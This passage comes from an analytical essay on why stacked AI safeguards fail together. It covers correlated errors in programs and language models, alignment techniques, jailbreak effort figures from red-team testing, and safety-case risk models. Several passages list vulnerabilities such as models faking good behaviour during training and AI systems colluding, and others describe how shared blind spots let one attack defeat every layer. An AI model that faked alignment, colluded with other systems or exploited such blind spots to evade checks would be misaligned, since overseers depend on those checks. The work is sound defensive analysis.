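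Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, where fewer than one would be expected, and eight failed together on two cases.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers.

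The result, published in 1986, started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the programs were too small, the testing was inadequate and the development process was too casual. They said their own experiments, with stricter methods, had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The critics had also counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent. A later NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, did test for independence and also rejected it.

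Knight and Leveson make the stronger case, though the evidence on both sides comes from short programs written by students. They also noticed that faults in seemingly unrelated parts of two programs could make both fail on the same input, because the input was awkward to handle. Comparing the designs of two safeguard layers may therefore fail to reveal a shared blind spot.

Extra versions did improve average reliability in the experiment. A single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average, and a majority vote among three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini complain in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that people often cite the experiment as a reason to avoid diverse versions, even though it found a more than tenfold average improvement. They add that the results varied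 widely, and some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

Testing can't easily show whether very reliable layers fail independently. If two layers each miss one attempt in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same attempt about once in 100 million. A company would need several hundred million realistic attempts to check that rate. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

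### Designs that differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams would find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If a company builds one layer by method A and another by method B, each method has its own difficulty function, and the chance that both layers miss a random attack is

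E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the attacks that are hard for one design to stop tend to be easy for the other, and the two layers together then stop more attacks than they would if they failed independently.

Suppose that both designs have the 10% miss probability of the earlier example, but a different tenth of attacks is hard for each. Two layers of the same design both miss 8.3% of attacks. One of each design both miss only 0.19%, less than the 1% for independent layers. With four layers, the mix matters a great deal:

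| Four layers | All miss a random attack |
|---|---|
| All of design A | 6.9% |
| Three of A, one of B | 0.075% |
| Two of A, two of B | 0.0017% |
| Independent | 0.01% |

Littlewood and Miller proved more generally that if the methods are equally good and equally different from each other, a company should spread its layers across them as evenly as it can. Their result applies when one working layer is enough to stop the attack. If the layers decide by majority vote, mixing methods can make the system worse.

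Layers could in theory fail together less often than independent layers would, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming this in a real application. When Littlewood and Miller divided Knight and Leveson's programs by university, the two difficulty functions were positively correlated. They found a negative correlation in a different experiment, which the review calls rather contrived. Using different methods still helps when the correlation is positive but imperfect. However, if the second method is much weaker than the first, two layers built with the better method may be safer than one of each.

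For AI systems, the most useful differences between layers are probably in what they examine. An attack that hides its meaning is hard to detect for every layer that relies on meaning, including the model's own refusals. But disguising a request doesn't get it past an identity check or remove a limit on what an agent's tools can do.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Language models have made it much cheaper to write extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the technique again. Many safeguard layers around AI systems are language models, so it matters whether models from different companies have different weaknesses.

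The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On the first, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. On the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer in more than 99.8% of the cases where both were wrong.

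Random choice is a lenient baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each mistake was. They tested 38 models (703 pairs) on ten sets of questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible, the average pair still scored above zero.

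They also tested whether a company could find pairs of models whose failures were less alike. They compressed the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts to measure how many patterns each pair's texts had in common. Shared failure averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most patterns in common and 0.086 among those with the fewest. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference. The relationship is modest, but it suggests that a company could learn something about shared failures without a set of attacks to test.

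More capable models seem to agree more in their errors. On the 71-model leaderboard, the rate of shared errors was 13.5 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy than when both were average. Sharing a company added only about two points. On the larger leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added five points, less than sharing a company or an architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy, that models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises. This may be because strong models no longer make careless errors, so the questions they still get wrong are mostly the ones that mislead every model. If so, better classifiers would miss fewer attacks, but their remaining misses would overlap more.

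A model is less effective at checking another model when both make the same errors. Kim and colleagues used some models as judges, treating their answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It overrated models from its own company the most.

Adding more judges helps less than one would expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on three sets of language questions and found that together they carried about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. These figures fit a standard formula for the effective number of votes,

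n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Here ρ is between about 0.33 and 0.44, and the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only two or three.

However, a panel can become more accurate without a measurable change in its effective number of votes. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), this happened when a signal from a separate verification step replaced one of seven judges. The gains came only on close decisions, where one vote could change the outcome.

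A chain of safeguards also differs from a vote because a single layer can block an attack. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A chain of safeguards is more like counting whether any model was right. It benefits more from diversity than a vote does, but it also blocks more legitimate requests.

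Even so, all 15 models failed on the same 1.6% of the questions. If each model had been wrong half the time and their errors had been independent, they would all have missed about one question in 33,000.

Confidence gives little warning of a shared error. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed on six of 46 difficult science questions, and the models tended to be confident in the errors they shared. The sample is too small for a reliable estimate of how often this happens. *JuryProbe* (2026) is more relevant to safeguards because it looks for false claims that a whole panel of judges accepts. In risky cases, it checks the claim against outside evidence instead of trusting the panel's agreement.

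These studies mostly measure models' errors on exam questions when nobody is trying to make them fail. They are good evidence against assuming that models from different companies fail independently, but they don't give a miss probability for any pair of safeguards. A model that can't solve a chemistry problem may still recognise that the question is dangerous.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

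Alignment techniques are ways of building or training an AI system so that it doesn't cause harm. The evidence on the weaknesses they share is mostly judgement. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai compare seven of these techniques. If ten techniques each had a 10% chance of failing and their failures were independent, they calculate that the chance of all ten failing would be one in ten billion. If the failures were perfectly correlated, it would be 10%. In the example with one hard kind of attack in ten, the chance of joint failure was 3.9%, far closer to 10% than to one in ten billion.

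They then judge whether each technique is vulnerable to seven conditions:

- developers are unwilling to accept the technique's cost, often a less capable system
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- models learn early in training to fake good behaviour
- AI systems collude with one another
- training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly
- judging an answer is about as hard as producing it
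- good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations

| Technique | How it works | Conditions it is vulnerable to |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates them, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
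| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter concepts inside the model | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems | 2 |

The first three techniques are cheap to use with current models but share five vulnerabilities, so Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone is risky. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the problems but cost too much for companies in a race. Debate and representation engineering look like the best affordable pair, since only bad generalisation from training clearly threatens both. This threatens six of the seven techniques, so Dung and Mai rank it among the most pressing research problems.

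The table records whether a technique is vulnerable to a condition, but not how likely the condition is or how often the technique would then fail, so it can't be turned into a correlation. Dung and Mai also chose general conditions that might affect many techniques and left out specific ones, such as the possibility that falsehoods win debates, which makes the overlap look larger than it would on a complete list. Some entries are open to dispute even by Dung and Mai's own account, since they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion but mark it as safe from both. They call the analysis exploratory, and its most useful result may be the questions it raises about which techniques to combine.

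Most of these techniques shape the model's own behaviour, so a company that used several would strengthen one layer, the trained model, rather than add new ones. Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and other outside controls, but regard them as promising additions because these controls work differently. Critical-systems engineers also rely on outside checks. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) found almost no mention of diversity or defence in depth in the AI safety frameworks they examined, and they likened fixing a model by adjusting the model itself to having a fox guard a henhouse.

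### The effective number of layers

In the running example, an attacker needs 100 days on average for each of four layers. Now suppose that one attacker in ten is working on a method that lies in a blind spot of all four. This attacker still needs 100 days on average to get past the first layer, but the same method then defeats the other three at once. Those stages have become formalities, and for this attacker k is 1. The overall probability of a breach is a mixture, like the pooled rates of weak and strong targets:

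F(t) = 0.1 × F₁(t) + 0.9 × F₄(t)

where F₁ and F₄ are the Erlang probabilities for one layer and four.

| Attackers whose method fits the blind spot | Mean time to breach | Breach within 30 days | Breach within 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 days | 0.027% | 49.5% |
| 1% | 397 days | 0.29% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 370 days | 2.6% | 54.3% |
| 69% | 193 days | 17.9% | 82.6% |

The last row is the earlier example with one hard kind of attack in ten, where a method that gets past the first layer has a 69% chance of getting past the other three. Even a 1% share raises the first month's risk more than tenfold, while the mean time to breach hardly changes. A shared shock has a similar effect on early risk, but it sets a floor that strengthening the layers cannot lower. Strengthening the first layer does help against a blind spot, because the attacker still has to find a way past that layer.

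The effective number of layers is the number of independent layers that would give the same probability of a breach. With a 10% share, the four layers are worth between two and three over the first month, but nearly four over a year. For filters that screen the same attempt, the effective number is

ln(joint miss probability) / ln(miss probability of one layer)

Four filters that together miss 6.9% of attacks, and separately miss 10%, are worth 1.2 independent filters.

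If one attacker in ten has a method that exploits a blind spot shared by every layer, adding a fifth 100-day layer that also has it lowers the risk of a breach within 30 days only from 2.62% to 2.59%. A fifth layer without the blind spot lowers the risk to 0.37%, or to 0.67% if that layer lasts only 50 days on average. A weaker layer without the blind spot can therefore reduce the risk much more than a stronger one that has it.

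Repair also loses much of its value, as it does against a shared shock. With resets every ten days, the risk of a breach within a year is 0.23% if no attacker can exploit the blind spot. It rises to about 10% if one attacker in ten can exploit it and the resets restore the layers without removing the blind spot.

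## Estimating the rates, and not knowing them

The running example assumes that each layer fails at a rate of 0.01 per day. A company that wants to use the model has to estimate the rates for its own layers, but evidence about AI safeguards rarely comes in breaches per day. Professional testers report hours of work, benchmarks give percentages, and incident records list the failures that somebody noticed. Converting any of these into a rate requires further assumptions.

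### Hours, dollars and percentages

The most direct evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose testers look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on many kinds of forbidden request. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got the first system to produce answers about biological misuse. The second system took more than seven hours to breach and required a new technique. AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, though it expected that a novice would need far longer than its experts.

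The time also depends on the topic. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) put the time at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, and found models with downloadable weights 15 times easier to break than closed ones. In 2026 AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, says AISI found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

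Each of these times is a single measurement. If the time to a jailbreak is exponential, one success after seven hours gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean of two to 276 hours. Ten minutes and seven hours differ 42-fold, but two equally strong systems would give times at least that far apart in about one comparison in 20. The improvement AISI measured is probably real, because jailbreaking the second system took a new technique, but its size is very uncertain.

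A universal jailbreak gets past the refusals and filters together, so it completes one stage in the Erlang model. Six or seven hours is about one working day, whereas the running example assumes 100 days per stage. That is far too long for filters that face a skilled team, though it may suit a novice who also has to avoid account bans.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. An attacker who spends $140 a day would take 100 days to spend $14,000, but a richer one could spend it in an afternoon.

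Developers also count computing time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that one part of the company's automated search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 hours on A100-class chips, not counting the attacking models. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had reported more than 700,000 hours. OpenAI says its newer attacking programs get more out of each hour, so the smaller figure doesn't mean the testing was weaker. The programs could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't. Computing hours are therefore a poor guide to how long an outside attacker would need.

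Benchmark percentages depend heavily on the choice of attacks. On a set of jailbreaks for high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of requests and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI had generated the set to defeat its earlier models and ran it without the other safeguards, so 5.8% is not a normal refusal rate for Sol. By contrast, Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with downloadable weights against known single-message attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, perhaps because they reject anything that looks like a jailbreak. The AI graders tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, and such errors limit how low a rate a benchmark can measure. If a layer misses 0.1% of attacks and the grader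 marks 1% of safe answers as unsafe, the measured miss probability is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

Incident records come from real use, but they seldom show how many people tried and failed. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards soon after its launch, and CybersecAsia reports that the discovery led to US export controls and a temporary global shutdown of the model. The incident shows that a capable team could succeed quickly, but it doesn't give a rate because nobody knows how many similar teams were trying. Incident records are also incomplete. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers need better ways to report the jailbreaks they find.

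### What a clean record shows

A test that ends without a breach still limits how high the rate can be. A layer with rate λ survives T days of attack with probability e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is 3.0. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about

3/T

because any higher rate would have produced a failure more than 95% of the time. After 300 clean days, a company can claim only that λ is at most 0.01 per day, the rate in the running example. If the layer failed once in that time and the company restored it, the limit rises to 4.7/T, or 0.016 per day.

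A layer usually passes such a test only if its true rate is well below the limit. A layer with a true rate of 0.01 per day has a 5% chance of surviving 300 days, while one with a rate of 0.001 per day has a 74% chance.

T counts only days when somebody is attacking and a failure would come to light. If the company hears about one failure in ten, the limit becomes 30/T, so 300 days without a reported failure give a limit of 0.1 per day. A bug bounty that receives no reports is hard to interpret because people may have tried and failed, lost interest, or sold what they found to someone else. The count also starts again whenever the company changes the layer, because the earlier days tested a different safeguard.

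Adding up the hours of many testers also assumes that the hazard is constant from the first hour. If 300 people spend ten hours each and find nothing, the formula treats their work as a single attempt of 3,000 hours and gives a limit of 0.001 per hour. But if a successful attack needs 20 hours of preparation, none of them could have found it.

The same formula works for attempts. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that FAR.AI used roughly 1,500 attacks, made by combining public jailbreaks with a few of its own. If each model faced all of them, the upper limit on the miss probability is 0.2% for the two that were not breached. At that limit, 100 attempts a day would lead to a breach after five days on average. The limit is too low, because combinations of the same ingredients are not 1,500 independent attempts, and a real attacker would adapt after each failure.

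### Rates too low to test

The limit falls only in proportion to the testing time, so very low rates take impractically long to prove. With resets every ten days, the running example has a mean time to breach of about 400 years. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take 1,200 years of tests without a breach.

In 1993, the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument about systems such as aircraft controls, where the target can be one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and the 3/T rule requires three times as long. They also approached the problem from the other direction, by asking what a clean record allows us to predict. If every rate seemed equally plausible before the test, the chance that a system with T clean days survives another t days is

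T / (T + t)

After 300 clean days, the chance of another 300 is therefore one half. Confidently predicting a long clean period requires either a clean record much longer than that period or strong evidence from outside testing.

Running many tests in parallel shortens the calendar time. A thousand teams could accumulate 1,200 years of attacks in about 14 months. But if the teams all use the same methods, they are repeating one test and could all miss the same weakness.

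### One uncertain rate for every layer

When nobody knows the rate λ, a company might use its best guess and calculate as before. This underestimates the early risk if the same uncertainty applies to all the layers. Suppose all four layers have the same λ, which is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019 per day. The mean is still 0.01, but the 30-day risk is 0.14% instead of 0.027%, as with an attacker of unknown skill. If one layer fails early, the others are also more likely to fail early.

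The early risk grows as the fourth power of λ, and the average of the two rates' fourth powers is 6.5 times the fourth power of their average. The true risk is either 0.28% or about one in 30 million, and the company doesn't know which. The 0.14% figure is only the average of these two risks.

Shared uncertainty is common because the same people usually test every layer. If real attackers work twice as fast as the testers, every estimated rate is half the true rate, and the calculated 30-day risk is about a thirteenth of the true risk. Separate errors matter less because they partly cancel in the product when one layer's estimated rate is too low and another's is too high.

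After a long period without a breach, the attacker has probably made progress through the layers, so the risk keeps rising if the rate is known. If the rate is uncertain, the same period is also evidence that the rate is low. This evidence eventually outweighs the attacker's probable progress, and the estimated risk falls.

| Days without a breach | Chance that λ is 0.019 | Breach in the next 30 days, λ uncertain | Breach in the next 30 days, λ known to be 0.01 |
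|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.14% | 0.027% |
| 100 | 47% | 5.9% | 2.5% |
| 200 | 32% | 7.4% | 6.7% |
| 365 | 8% | 2.4% | 12% |
| 600 | 0.4% | 0.19% | 16% |

A company learns almost nothing from the first 100 days without a breach, since even weak layers rarely all fail that soon. It learns much faster if it can see each layer separately. If it knows that the attacker has not passed the first layer after 100 days, the chance of the high rate falls to 14%, compared with 47% if it knows only that there has been no breach.

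How much a quiet year should reassure a company depends on what it believed at the start. If it had given the low rate only a 1% chance, then after a quiet year it should still think the high rate 89% likely and put the risk over the next 30 days at 28%. Two companies with identical records can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making an arithmetic mistake.

### Testing layers separately and together

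Separate tests can measure how often each layer fails but not how often the layers fail on the same attack. Suppose two filters each miss 100 of the same 1,000 test attacks. If the misses are independent, about ten attacks get past both. The real number could be anywhere from zero to 100 without changing either filter's score.

To find the overlap, testers have to run the same attacks against both filters and record both decisions. A normal end-to-end test loses some of this information, because once the first filter blocks an attack, testers can't see whether the second would have caught it. They can get the missing information by having every layer judge every attack, even after another layer has blocked it, but this takes more computing.

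OpenAI trains Astra's biological refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them. This should reduce shared mistakes, but measuring by how much requires testing the two together. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's refusals alone handled 99.8% of severe biological requests safely and 97.0% of dual-use ones, which have both harmless and harmful applications. SecureBio, an outside group, tested a configuration with safeguards that refused only 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should. Extra filters can't make a system refuse less, so the gap must come mostly from differences in the requests and the scoring. Multiplying one organisation's miss rate by the other's would therefore be meaningless.

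End-to-end tests also reveal problems between the layers, such as a filter that never receives part of the conversation. OpenAI searched for jailbreaks against the model and its safeguards together. It also hired four private testing organisations, which could see which stage had blocked an attempt. They found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria for severity. That feedback lets testers get past the layers one at a time, so their failure is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than the failure of outsiders who put in the same effort without it.

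Full breaches are rare, so an end-to-end test without one reveals little about the individual layers. If all four layers have the same breach rate, 300 days without a full breach only shows that the rate is at most 0.026 per day. If each layer had instead survived 300 days of separate testing, the limit would be 0.01 per day. At 0.026 per day, the risk of a full breach within 30 days could be as high as 0.8%.

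Proving the running example's 30-day risk of 0.027% without assuming independence would take about 11,300 separate 30-day attacks, all unsuccessful, which amounts to 930 years of attacks. A more realistic programme could still detect a large common cause. The 5% shock discussed earlier raises the 30-day risk to 1.51%, and 200 unsuccessful attacks would be enough to rule out a risk that high. But the shock must be able to occur in the test, and a careless change to the live system, for example, will not appear in a test that runs on a separate copy.

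### Counting layers from breach times

In principle, we can estimate the number of layers from the spread of breach times. The Erlang distribution's coefficient of variation is 1/√k, so

k = (mean / standard deviation)²

In an Erlang model, breach times with a mean of 400 days and a standard deviation of 200 days imply four layers. Estimating the number of layers, k, this way requires many breaches, even under ideal conditions. With 20 breaches, the best estimate of k has a standard error of about 1.2, which is too large to tell four layers from five.

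Differences between attackers or systems make the estimate much worse, because they widen the spread without changing the number of layers. Let c be the coefficient of variation of the mean time per layer across the cases in the data. The squared coefficient of variation of the breach times is then

(1 + c²)/k + c²

If c is 0.5, the estimated number of layers is 1.8 when there are four. If half of the cases have a rate of 0.001 and half have 0.019, the estimate for four layers is 0.8. However many layers there are, the estimate cannot exceed 1/c², which is 4 in the first example and 1.2 in the second.

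The growth of the early risk is a better guide. Each possible rate gives an early risk that grows as the k-th power of time, so the average over rates does too. In the running example, the risk grows 12.6-fold between day 30 and day 60, or 10.3-fold with the two uncertain rates, while with a single layer it would only double. But early breaches are rare, so a researcher would need records of about 7,000 attackers, including those who failed, to see ten breaches within 30 days. A common cause would also hide the pattern, because its early risk grows only in proportion to time.

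### From testers' hours to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) avoids estimating λ and k by starting from the work an attacker has to do. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one concerns novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who would need more than two weeks of work to cause large-scale harm.

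Experts first write a set of harmful requests that such a person might make. Paid testers then try to get answers from the protected system, and the developer plots the hours each tester has spent against the number of requests answered. To avoid constant interruptions, the developer tells testers when it would have banned their accounts instead of banning them. For each of these bans, it adds the time that a second team needed to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

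The next step converts time into risk. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the average damage from a success, f(t) the density of the time people are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after t days. The expected annual damage is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this with no AI assistant and with the protected one, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds. (The paper's printed formula for the first case uses the success curve for an unprotected assistant, which must be a misprint.) Safeguards enter by delaying the attacker. If someone makes Q useful requests per day, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes an extra time E(r), then the chance of success that an unprotected assistant would give after r/Q days comes only after

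r/Q + E(r)

days. An invented example shows why the shape of E(r) matters. Say that success takes 100 answers at five a day, people work eight hours a day, and the time they are willing to spend is exponential with a mean of 30 days.

| Cost of getting past the safeguards | Days needed | Attackers who persist that long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 51% |
| Seven hours, once | 21 | 50% |
| Seven hours for each day of requests | 37.5 | 29% |
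| Two hours for each request | 45 | 22% |

The hours AISI reports for finding a universal jailbreak are hard to interpret without knowing how long the jailbreak lasts once found. If it takes seven hours to find and then works indefinitely, the delay hardly protects against a project of several weeks. If the developer patches each jailbreak after a day of use, the same seven hours cut the risk by 44%. The hypothetical developer in the safety case retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks.

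Unlike multiplying separate failure rates, this approach does not require the developer to know whether the refusals and classifiers fail independently. The testers face both layers together, so the hours they take to breach them reflect any shared blind spot they find.

The risk estimate still depends on expert judgement. Experts estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist, how much damage a success would do and how often they would succeed without AI. They also judge whether the requests are representative and whether the testers are at least as capable as the attackers. The number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success are multiplied together, so doubling all three makes the estimated risk eight times as high. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They recommend cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution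 leads to false alarms and needless burdens on companies.

They acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but think developers can make each one err on the side of caution. One assumption is that attempts are independent. A jailbreak shared online would violate this by helping everyone at once, so they simulate a sudden collapse of all the safeguards. With their example parameters, the risk crosses the acceptable threshold three months later, because novices need time to make use of the model. A developer that keeps testing after release and can fix the problem or restrict access within one month would be fast enough. One month is too slow for harm that takes only days or a few requests, and they leave that case as an open problem.
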